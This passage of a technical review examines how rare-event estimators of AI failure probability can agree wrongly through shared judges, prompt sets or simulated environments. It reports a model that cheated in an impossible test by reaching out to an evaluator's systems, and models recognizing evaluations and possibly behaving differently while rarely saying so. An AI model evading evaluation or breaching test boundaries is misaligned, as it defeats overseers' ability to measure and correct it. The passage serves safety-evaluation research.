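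Higher failure rates also came with worse coverage. With a budget of about half a million inferences, the average forward KL of fine-tuning fell from 10.0 to 4.6 when Xun and colleagues lowered the required rate from 10% to 1%. The looser rule let them choose an earlier version of the model that had changed less. In terms of the variance formula, they accepted more event scarcity to reduce weight dispersion.

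The benchmark is limited to a small model, answers of at most 50 tokens and behaviors that a text rule can recognize. Xun and colleagues also tried prompting and steering on two models with about 30 billion parameters, and the divergences were still high. Every method did worse on two more complicated behaviors that a language model had to judge, partly because the divergence accumulates over a longer answer. The benchmark leaves out methods that need a continuous progress score. It also leaves out the training procedure of Yang and colleagues, who tested it separately on 319 events with known probabilities.

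### Most of the errors go the same way

Xun and colleagues also used each proposal to estimate the probability of the behavior from 960 samples. The two best prompting methods were off by a factor of between 20 and 90 on average, and fine-tuning with the largest budget was off by a factor of about four. Counting the genuine examples in the fine-tuning data would have given a much better estimate, because the median task had 1,221 of them at that budget, enough for a relative standard error of about 3%.

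A rule of thumb explains which estimates failed. An accurate estimate needs about exp(forward KL)/r samples, where r is the share of the proposal's answers that show the behavior. Of the 4,968 proposals that reached the 10% threshold, 1,394 needed fewer than 960 samples by this rule, and their median estimate was about 7% too low. The others mostly underestimated the probability, and their estimates tended to be lower the more samples they needed.

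This makes an accidental match more likely even when two teams use different proposals. The earlier calculation assumed that separate errors scatter the estimates over seven orders of magnitude, which gave a wrong pair a 5% chance of agreeing. If the estimates instead spread evenly between the true value and a hundredth of it, the chance is about 17%. A match between two estimates with no shared error would then raise the probability that they are accurate from 0.6 to 0.89, instead of to 0.96.

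## Can they agree because they share an environment, a prompt set or a judge?

A poor progress score or proposal makes a typical estimate wrong, but enough extra runs would correct it if the estimator is unbiased. A faulty judge, an unrepresentative prompt set or an unrealistic environment changes the quantity that the estimator measures. With more runs, every method that shares the same flawed component, including plain Monte Carlo, therefore converges on the same wrong number.

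### False alarms and misses

If p is the true failure probability, m the share of failures that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and the judge catches every harmful run but also wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000. The measured rate is then 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and about 99 of every 100 flags are false. If the developer made the model a hundred times safer, the measured rate would fall by only 1%.

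Estimators that share a judge can agree on a wrong estimate. Suppose the database agent's only failure route is the password, and the judge flags every run that enters the live database, whether or not the agent deletes a table there. The agent enters it in 0.01² of its runs, or one in 10,000. A thousand importance sampling runs give an estimate of 10⁻⁴ with a relative standard error of 8%, and splitting gives the same estimate with a relative standard error of 14%. The straight-line extrapolation still gives the correct 10⁻⁶ because it counts completed stages and doesn't use the judge, but a developer who went with the majority would reject it.

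If false alarms were scattered at random among harmless runs, a thousand importance sampling runs would contain none 92% of the time. The importance sampling estimate would therefore usually be about 10⁻⁶, which is correct, and would disagree with plain Monte Carlo. With many more runs, the two methods would agree on the incorrect value of 10⁻⁴.

Subtracting the false alarms rarely works at such low rates. If the developer knows that f is 10⁻⁴ to within 10%, the uncertainty is still 10⁻⁵, ten times the target probability. Keeping false alarms below a tenth of the target would require f to be under 10⁻⁷, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million harmless runs without a false alarm. Reading the flagged runs takes much less work. In the database example, importance sampling flags about 250 of its 1,000 runs. A reader would find that half of those were harmless, and the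 other half would give an estimate of 10⁻⁶.

Reading flagged runs doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. Suppose the agent can also delete tables by running the cleanup script, which raises the target probability to 10⁻⁵, but the judge recognizes a deletion only if the agent types the command itself. Every estimate is then about 10⁻⁶, even from a method that covers the script route perfectly. Misses are less serious when they don't depend on the kind of failure. If the judge misses 10% of failures at random, the estimates are 10% too low, however rare the failure is.

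The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem when it used a monitor to look for models cheating in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated the miss rate from examples of cheating that people had identified. It still describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A miss rate measured on known examples applies only to the kinds of cheating people have already noticed.

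### Prompts from random numbers

A shared prompt set can also make estimates agree on a probability that doesn't apply to real use. Eshra and colleagues at least make the choice of prompts explicit, by fixing the prompt distribution before they estimate anything. Their method, RARETRAP, measures how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens, or repeats itself almost completely. It works as follows:

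1. Draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Use fixed matrices to turn them into 40 points in the space where a chosen language model, the surrogate, represents its tokens.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token and convert the 40 tokens into text.
4. Send this prompt to the model under test and score the response for length or repetition.
5. Apply multilevel splitting with thresholds chosen along the way, as Webb and colleagues do, keeping the top 100 of 1,000 prompts at each level.

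Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain Monte Carlo in four cases. Each time, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain Monte Carlo. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these tests, and they warn that tied scores could bias the estimates.

This agreement is good evidence that the splitting works, but the result depends heavily on the surrogate. The table gives the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens when the surrogate is the model itself and when it is the small model Qwen3-0.6B.

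| Model under test | Own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The two estimates for Nemotron, 0.93% and 54.5%, differ by a factor of nearly 60, but each may be accurate for its own prompts. A second estimator that used the Qwen3-0.6B prompts would probably also give about 0.93% and fail to reveal the higher rate. The estimates for Qwen3-14B, which has the same vocabulary as Qwen3-0.6B, are close together.

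These prompts are far from ordinary use. Phi-4-reasoning, another model in the study, wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to each of its first 200 prompts, with either surrogate, and a model that did this for real users would be almost unusable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts in the initial sample, so the model's estimate of 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ applies to the model and filter together.

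The method is more useful for comparing models on identical prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the probability of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models. These comparisons still depend on the surrogate. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen3.8-27B to repeat itself on one set of prompts, and seven times as likely on another. Reweighting the results to match real traffic would require knowing how likely real users are to send each prompt, which nobody knows. OpenAI's deployment simulation instead replays real conversations.

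### A simulated world that the model may recognize

Splitting an agent's run requires exact copies of its files and tools, which a developer can make in a simulation but rarely in a live system. Rare-event methods therefore depend on simulated environments even more than ordinary testing does. Suppose the simulated log file always contains the administrator's password, but only one real log in ten does. The database agent's failure probability is then 10⁻⁷ in deployment, while every method that uses the simulation gives 10⁻⁶.

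A fault in the environment can also provoke failures. In one case, the UK AI Security Institute accidentally set up a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. A failure rate from that test would measure how the model behaves when its task is impossible.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behavior. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a benchmark. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

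Their main measure is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model did best.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what models notice without being asked, assuming the models answer honestly. The comparison is imperfect because the real transcripts come from public sources, which may not resemble any company's traffic. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also affected the scores. In a separate comparison of six models, which model wrote the transcript explained 11% of the variation.

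A model's written output does not reliably reveal this awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy institute, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% of evaluations and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

Suppose the database agent fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in deployment and never fails when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of test runs, regardless of how risky they are, every estimator gives 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times too low. If it recognizes 99%, they all give 10⁻⁷, which is a hundred times too low. The estimates can also be too high. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it knows that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

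Researchers disagree about how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described by Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, acknowledges that the company's models did so in some scenarios. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models act little differently when they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

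Recognition could have a small effect on typical behavior and still have a large effect on rare failures. If recognition prevented a failure that would otherwise occur in one run in 100,000, a study of a few thousand runs would almost certainly show no difference.

### Crystals that form too fast

Physicists have spent more than two decades studying a case where simulation methods agreed with one another but not with experiment. It involves hard spheres, particles that affect one another only by colliding. Experiments approximate them with tiny plastic balls suspended in a liquid. When the balls fill enough of the volume, the suspension can freeze into a crystal, but first a small cluster has to grow by chance to a critical size. The rate at which such clusters appear is called the nucleation rate, and it is extremely low just above the freezing density.

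In 2001 Auer and Frenkel calculated the rate and found that it was far below the experimental values, but it was unclear where the difference came from. Filion, Hermes and colleagues (2010), in *Crystal nucleation of hard spheres*, therefore compared three simulation methods:

- Molecular dynamics follows the particles and waits for a crystal to form, so it is the equivalent of plain Monte Carlo.
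- Umbrella sampling pushes the simulation toward larger clusters and then corrects for the push, much like importance sampling.
- Forward-flux sampling is the form of splitting described earlier, with milestones set by the size of the largest cluster.

The three methods agreed within their error bars, but the error bars were wide. At the lowest density, where molecular dynamics was impractical, those for the other two methods spanned two to three orders of magnitude. When Filion and colleagues repeated the first eight stages of forward-flux sampling 12 times with various simulation settings, the combined probability ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. The gap between simulation and experiment was still much larger, with crystals at low densities appearing up to 10¹² times as fast in the laboratory as in the simulations.

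Umbrella sampling and forward-flux sampling both used cluster size as their progress score, so a bad score could have biased both. Gispen and Dijkstra (2023), in *Brute-force nucleation rates of hard spheres compared with rare-event methods*, tested this by running ordinary simulations at lower densities than anyone had before. They detected crystals from a drop in pressure instead of cluster size. Their rates matched umbrella sampling very well, while forward-flux sampling was slightly low, an error in the same direction as Haji-Akbari had found. This makes the score an unlikely cause of the gap between simulated and experimental rates. However, only three crystals formed at their lowest density, and the gap is largest at densities that ordinary simulation still can't reach.

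In *Hard sphere crystal nucleation rates*, Wöhler and Schilling (2022) also confirmed the older simulations, and argued that the error was in how the experiments were interpreted. Most of those experiments inferred the number of crystals from scattered light, by dividing the total crystal volume by the average volume of a crystal. In the new simulations, a growing cluster usually developed several domains with different orientations, and each domain scatters light like a separate crystal. Wöhler and Schilling concluded that the experimenters had counted domains, so that "different quantities were compared under the same name". Filion and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation.

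This could also explain why the experimental rates change so little with density. In Wöhler and Schilling's model, when nucleation is rare, domains form at a rate proportional to the fourth root of the nucleation rate. If the nucleation rate falls by a factor of 10¹², the domain rate falls by a factor of only 10³. When they converted the simulated rates to domain rates, the gap closed.

The review *Colloidal Hard Spheres* (2023) objects that each crystal would need about 10¹⁰ domains. Even a tenth of that number, with domains ten particles wide, would make a crystal 5 millimeters across, which would quickly sink. The review also casts doubt on the explanation in *Heterogeneous versus homogeneous crystal nucleation in hard spheres* (2021) that the experiments included crystals that had started on the container walls. The older measurements came from the center of the container, where experimenters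 would probably have noticed large crystals arriving from the walls.

An error in the measured density could also explain the discrepancy. In Gispen and Dijkstra's simulations, raising the fraction of the volume filled by spheres from 0.528 to 0.537 made nucleation 50,000 times as fast. According to the review, shifting the experimental volume fractions by 0.01, about the size of their uncertainty, would largely remove the discrepancy. The review does not settle why the error would be in the same direction in so many experiments.

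The most recent evidence makes this explanation more plausible. In *The Free-Energy Barrier of Precritical Nuclei in Hard Spheres*, Kürten, Castagnède and colleagues (2025) located individual particles with a microscope and reduced the uncertainty in the density to below 0.0025. They counted clusters still too small to keep growing, and added the microscope's tracking errors to the simulations for a fair comparison. Experiment and simulation showed no meaningful difference at low densities. At the two highest densities, the difference would change the nucleation rate by a factor of only about 2.7. Kürten and colleagues suspect that the older experiments had the wrong density, but they did not measure clusters of the critical size, so the cause of the original gap is still uncertain.

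These explanations correspond to errors a developer could make with an AI model. Counting domains as crystals is a judge error, a wrong density means the test conditions don't match the real ones, and crystals on the walls are a failure route the simulated environment leaves out. The case also shows that a mismatch with outside data doesn't prove the estimators wrong. A failure rate observed in deployment also depends on a judge, which may miss failures or raise false alarms.

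Filion and colleagues concluded from the agreement only that the simulation method had not caused the gap with experiment, and later work supports this. Similarly, when importance sampling and splitting agree without sharing a progress score or a proposal, a developer can conclude that the calculation is probably sound for the prompts, environment and judge that both methods used. If the failure rate in deployment differs, those three are the first things to check.

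## How do the estimators compare when the true probability is known?

Physicists could not settle the dispute over hard spheres quickly because nobody knew the true nucleation rate. Language model researchers can avoid this problem by choosing artificial failures, such as the appearance of a particular word, whose probability they can also obtain in another way. They can then check whether estimates that agree are correct. Several such tests exist, and in a few of them, pairs of methods were wrong together.

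### Where the reference probabilities come from

The simplest way to get a reference probability is brute-force sampling. Wu and Hilton ran small models on 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often the models output each token. The reference probabilities of the rarest tokens are still uncertain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times, which gives a relative standard error of 48%, as Parulekar and Liu calculate. The error is 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷.

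Yang and colleagues use a much cheaper method when the event is that a chosen token v appears somewhere in an output of L tokens. An output can contain its first v at only one position, so the probabilities of the possible positions add up:

P(v appears) = Σₜ P(the first v is at position t), for t from 1 to L

For the first v to be at position t, the model must write t − 1 tokens without v and then write v. The model itself calculates the chance of that last step, because it gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. Averaging over ordinary outputs y gives

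P(v appears) = E[ Σₜ P(v | y₁…yₜ₋₁) × 1(v is not among y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

where E is the average and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This first-hit identity replaces a random draw with its known probability, which leaves the average unchanged and removes most of the noise. If v has a probability of 10⁻⁹ at each of ten positions, a single output already gives the answer, 10⁻⁸. Counting would take about 100 million outputs to see v once.

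The same outputs provide a reference probability for every token in the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues used 1,024,000 outputs of 50 tokens each to estimate a probability of 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ for one token in GPT-2 Small, with a relative standard error of 0.74%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 4.6 trillion outputs for the same precision.

The identity helps less when earlier steps are also rare. For three words that must appear in a fixed order, only outputs that already contain the first two contribute to the average. The rarest such event had a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, and its estimate had a relative standard error of 7%. The average can also be too low because it comes from a finite sample. If most of a token's probability came from a context that the model writes once in 100 million outputs, a million outputs would usually miss it, and the standard error would be small even though the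 estimate was too low.

### Four methods on small transformers

Wu and Hilton compared four estimators on transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. Each model read a prompt of 21 to 34 tokens and output its most likely next token. Wu and Hilton drew the prompts from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and random English words, and sampled each token independently. For each model and distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could use roughly 65,536 model runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain Monte Carlo.

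Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the prompts:

- The **token-by-token sampler** (ITGIS) treats each position in the prompt separately and favors tokens that tend to raise the target's logit.
- The **random-walk sampler** (MHIS) changes one token of a prompt at a time and favors prompts in which the target's logit is high, so it can take advantage of combinations of tokens.

The other two can give an estimate without finding a single prompt that produces the target:

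- The **recombination method** (QLD) records the model's activations just before the output for 65,536 random prompts. It splits each activation into a part that points toward the target token and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder. This gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target.
- The **Gaussian fit** (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and reads off the chance that the gap closes.

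The recombination method is accurate only if the two parts of an activation vary independently. Wu and Hilton choose the split so that the parts are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

The reported errors are squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts them into the typical factor by which an estimate is too high or too low. The first row shows the error from guessing the same probability for every token.

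| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian fit | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombination | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Token-by-token sampler | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Random-walk sampler | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The two samplers did best. The token-by-token sampler lost accuracy as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Extra samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, and it remained worse than the samplers. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption, which causes a bias that more samples can't remove.

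These errors look smaller than the ones a developer would see in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates x through a curve, axᶜ + b, whose three parameters they fitted to the reference probabilities of the other tokens. A developer who doesn't know any reference probabilities can't fit such a curve. The constant b turns a zero into a plausible small number, and the multiplier a corrects for any constant factor, so a method whose estimates were always a hundred times too low would get a perfect score. Fitting different methods to the same reference probabilities would also make them agree more closely than their raw estimates do.

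### The same tokens without the correction

Parulekar and Liu returned to this benchmark and scored the raw estimates. They kept three of the methods, fixed a bug in the recombination method, and added their own activation splitting, described earlier. For a true probability p and an estimate e, their penalty is

p^(α−2) × ∫ₚᵉ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α determines how much worse it is to be too low than too high. If α is 1.5, the penalty is about the same in both directions, at 3 for an error of a factor of 10, 16 for a factor of 100 and 59 for a factor of 1,000. If α is 2, the penalty is only 6 for an estimate that is 1,000 times too high, but about 990 for one that is 1,000 times too low. The table gives the average penalty over the eight prompt distributions.

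| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,500 |
| Recombination | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
| Token-by-token sampler | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Random-walk sampler | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, activation splitting scores better for two models and about the same as recombination for the third. When underestimates are penalized more, recombination scores better for all three, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and the penalty for that is small. Estimates from activation splitting are centered closer to the true probability but vary more, and some are far too low.

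Both importance samplers come last in this test, although they beat recombination in the earlier one. They often find no prompt that produces a very rare token, and then they return zero. The fitted curve had hidden this failure. It is especially misleading for a developer who compares the two samplers, because both can return zero and so agree perfectly, however large the true probability is.

The ranking also depends on how rare the tokens are. For tokens that appeared more than 2,000 times in the reference sample (a probability above about 5 × 10⁻⁷), recombination beat activation splitting on the two larger models, even with equal penalties. For rarer tokens, activation splitting did better on all three models. The reference probabilities are least reliable for the rarest group, but activation splitting also did better for tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times, whose reference probabilities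 are accurate to about 14% or better.

Parulekar and Liu also measured how much a developer would learn by repeating an estimate. They ran activation splitting and recombination five times on each of 264 targets. The typical spread between repeats was at most 0.10 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.3, while the spread of errors between tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. Differences between repeats accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in log error, so the errors of two repeats had a correlation of at least 0.988. By the formula for correlated estimates, five repeats gave about as much information as 1.01 independent estimates.

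Activation splitting's internal checks also looked normal in runs whose estimates were far too low. The method moves its copies at random, and in those runs it still accepted about the intended share of moves. The smooth distribution that it fits to the activations probably caused the low estimates. Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy the tails of this distribution were for 12 tokens on hexadecimal prompts. With a Gaussian distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with none with the heaviest tails.

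### A trained proposal and 319 events

Yang and colleagues tested their trained proposals on events that arise from randomness in the model's output, with the prompt fixed. Of the 319 events, 246 occur when a single token appears, 63 when a simple classifier scores the text above a profanity threshold, and 10 when three tokens all appear. The models were GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion), and the outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long.

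Their main measure is the absolute log error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. They avoid the usual measure, the average squared relative error, because it favors methods that estimate too low. A method that always returned zero would score 1, while a single estimate ten times too high adds 81 to the sum being averaged. In one of their trials, the event with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement in squared error, because nearly all its estimates were too low.

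For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in ten-token outputs from GPT-2, the trained proposal needed about 350 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repeats, while plain Monte Carlo needed about 87 million. Even with training included, the proposal was about 1,750 times as efficient. With 128 samples, 95% of estimates for the rarest GPT-2 tokens were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability.

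Events that can happen in several ways were harder to estimate. The words "the", "was" and "connect" appear in that order with probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, and in any order with probability 3.72 × 10⁻⁶. The second event is about three times as common, but the proposal needed 4,096 samples for it and only 1,152 for the first, because it had to cover six orders.

Yang and colleagues also tried Dorman and colleagues' method, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) that repeatedly edits a text. Each edit cuts the text at a random point, and the model rewrites the rest. The chain favors texts with a higher score, which here is the target token's average log-probability. MCMC used 1.38 times as much computation as the trained proposal. The table gives the results for five word fragments in ten-token outputs.

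| Token | Reference probability | Trained proposal | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.78 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.42 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| sembly | 1.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.35 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.29 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

MCMC worked well for the most common token but recorded no hits for the three rarest. Its standard check, the Gelman-Rubin diagnostic, did not reliably reveal the failure, because it measures how similar separate chains are, and chains that have all missed the event can be very similar. Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every token, so a version tuned for each event might do better. Dorman and colleagues also designed the method for a different purpose, mapping the whole distribution of a score such as readability.

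### Two shortcuts for agents

For multi-step agents, the closest test involves rare successes rather than rare failures. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) proposed two ways to estimate how often an agent would complete a task at which it almost never succeeds. The milestone method divides the task into subtasks and combines their success rates. In the expert best-of-N method, a person chooses the best of N actions the agent suggests, and the calculation lowers the estimate to account for this help.

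*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked both methods against the agents' actual success rates. Both had less variance than plain Monte Carlo, but both were biased downward. The milestone method underestimated the success rate for many realistic tasks, and the expert method underestimated it for every task, and by more.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the milestone method's error to its restrictive assumptions. The earlier hidden-variable example shows one way such an error can arise.

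They trace the expert method's error to the factor that corrects for the expert's help. Suppose the expert chooses from ten suggestions and the calculation divides by ten. If three of the ten would have worked, the agent had a 30% chance of choosing one of them by itself, so the estimate is three times too low. After four such choices, it is 81 times too low.

Both methods therefore underestimated the agent's capability, though for different reasons. If they had given similar estimates for a task, a developer might have taken the agreement as confirmation that those low estimates were correct.

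### Do the methods fail on the same events?

The most important question for agreement is whether two methods make the same error on the same event, and the published results provide little evidence on it. Wu and Hilton, and also Parulekar and Liu, give average losses and scatterplots, which don't let a reader reliably match two methods' errors on the same token. Yang and colleagues give paired estimates for only the five tokens above. Liu and colleagues provide a few more in their tests of weighted ensemble sampling.

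The next table lists six pairs of estimates from these tests that are within a factor of 1.5 of each other. The first two pairs compare the trained proposal with MCMC. The third comes from the toxicity test, in which two proposal-based methods reused samples from a narrower definition of failure. The last three compare importance sampling with weighted ensemble sampling guided by the harmfulness score.

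| Event | First estimate / reference | Second estimate / reference | Gap between estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "mere" | 1.01 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Token "atten" | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Toxicity score of at least 3 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 7% |
| Disinformation | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1% |
| Hate and harassment | 0.56 | 0.54 | 3% |
| Illegal goods | 2.28 | 1.60 | 43% |

In five of the six pairs, the gap between the estimates is smaller than the error of either one. A developer who used the gap as an error bar for "atten" would have reported a precision of 1% when both estimates were 35% too low. But no estimate is off by more than a factor of 2.6, so all six pairs would have been good enough for a developer who needed only the right order of magnitude.

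These pairs can't show how common shared errors are, because they were selected for matching and the same papers contain many mismatches, including the three tokens for which MCMC found nothing. Chance could also explain some of the pairs. MCMC found "atten" only about eight times, so its relative standard error was at least a third, and an estimate 35% too low would not be unusual. Both methods used the same score for that token, so a shared weakness is possible, but one event is too little evidence to separate it from chance.

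An error in the reference can also look like an error shared by both estimators. For example, if the reference for illegal goods is too low, that could explain why both estimates appear too high.

Under the penalty that falls mainly on underestimates, Parulekar and Liu found that three of the four methods (the token-by-token sampler, activation splitting and recombination) had their highest average loss on hexadecimal prompts for all three models. If each method's worst distribution were random, all three methods would share the same one for a given model only one time in 64. Even recombination, which usually overestimates, must have been far too low for some hexadecimal tokens in the two larger models, because overestimates could not produce average penalties in the thousands.

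The hint is weak because a single estimate near zero could account for recombination's whole average, and the three methods may have missed different tokens. The random-walk sampler was the exception. On the two-layer model, its penalty was lower for hexadecimal prompts than for any of the other seven distributions. A developer comparing any two of the other methods on those prompts would have gained more from adding the random-walk sampler than from adding the third.

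A second comparison ranks the eight distributions by each method's penalty, counting errors in both directions equally. The rankings for the two importance samplers are almost unrelated, with an average correlation of about −0.1 across the three models. For the random-walk sampler and recombination, the average correlation is about 0.6, so their penalties tend to be high on the same distributions. But the random-walk sampler usually errs by returning zero and recombination by overestimating, so their errors would typically make the two estimates disagree. Both correlations are rough because there are only eight distributions per model.

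Yang and colleagues' tests also show that estimators using the same score need not make the same error. They gave the same score to a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which on average did slightly worse than plain Monte Carlo on ten rare tokens. Comparing its estimates with those from the trained proposal would usually have made its failure obvious.

To measure joint errors, a study should publish every method's raw estimate for each event, including zeros, alongside the reference and its uncertainty. It should also report the correlation between the methods' log errors, separately for common and rare events. Developers would benefit most from knowing how often two estimates that agree to within, say, a factor of 1.5 are both badly wrong. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule had to assume this frequency.

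This would not require a new experiment, because Parulekar and Liu ran all four methods on the same 5,926 combinations of token, prompt distribution and model. Noise in the references would slightly inflate the correlations, because both errors include it. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹, it adds about 0.04 to the covariance of the log₁₀ errors. The variance of activation splitting's log₁₀ errors is between about 0.5 and 10, so the correction would be small.

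Such a study should pay particular attention to how importance sampling over prompts compares with a method that extrapolates from activations. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly search for an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the output as random would give the right probability. Extrapolation can also fail where importance sampling works, when a search easily finds the dangerous prompts but the activations don't follow the assumed distribution. Since the two methods depend on different things, a match between their nonzero estimates should be less likely to happen by accident than a match between two searches.

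### Can a word stand in for an agent's failure?

Almost all of these tests define the event by which tokens appear, because that makes a reference probability feasible to compute. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, and that the failures people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the outside world. Their prompts also differ from real ones because each token is independent of the others.

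Token events do reproduce one important difficulty. A word can appear at any position and after many different beginnings, so a proposal must cover many different sequences. Yang and colleagues chose token events for this reason. They also point out that Jones and colleagues used the presence of keywords as a sign of harmful information.

However, the search for a word is unusually easy to guide. The model outputs the word's probability at every step, and raising that probability makes every route to the word more likely. No comparable signal exists for "the agent deletes live data". A score based on typing the delete command would miss a deletion made through the cleanup script. Yang and colleagues used informative scores to study the training of proposals separately from the choice of score, so their method would probably do worse on a failure that nobody knows how to score.

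The efficiency gains also shrank as the events became more complicated. Counting the compute used for training, the best gain was 35-fold for three words in a fixed order and 11-fold for three words in any order. Four of the five any-order events took more compute to estimate with a trained proposal than with plain Monte Carlo, although those events were also more common. An agent's failure may depend on thousands of tokens and several tool calls, while the outputs in these tests were only 50 tokens long.

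The first-hit identity could still help with agents in a limited way. In the original example with one failure route, about 100 of a million plain runs of the database agent enter the live database. If the developer could calculate the chance that each of these runs then deletes a table, adding up those chances and dividing by a million would estimate the failure probability with a relative standard error of about 10%, compared with 100% from counting failures. This requires the deletion to be a single command whose probability the developer can read from the model. If the agent can phrase the command in many ways, the developer must add up the probabilities of all the phrasings, and leaving any out makes the reference too low.

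In tests on token events, deciding whether a word appears requires no judgment, and the model does not act in an environment. These tests can therefore reveal errors from a score, a proposal or an assumed distribution, but not from a faulty judge or an unrealistic simulation. The text rules in PosteriorBench have the same limitation, while SCARCE has a more realistic judge but less certain references. As a step toward harder cases, Wu and Hilton suggest defining the failure as a second model's answer to a fixed question, such as whether a piece of code contains bugs. This event would have an exact probability, but the probability would include the second model's mistakes.

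## Do forecasts from small samples match what larger samples show later?

Researchers can calculate reference probabilities for words and tokens, but not for most of the failures developers worry about. They can still forecast such a failure from a small sample and check the forecast against a larger sample collected later. The larger sample is plain Monte Carlo, so it doesn't depend on a proposal, a progress score or a fitted curve. However, if it uses the same prompts, environment and judge as the forecast, it can't reveal errors in them.

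### From a thousand prompts to ninety thousand

To test their Gumbel-tail forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 prompts designed to obtain instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided these prompts into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate test sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For four models, they then used each small set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the larger one.

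The log-normal forecasts used for comparison fit a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts in the small set, so ordinary prompts determine the shape of the tail. The Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores.

The table gives the average size of the log error. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. The researchers measured it using the probability of a single revealing keyword, because a whole harmful sentence rarely has a probability that high.

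| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

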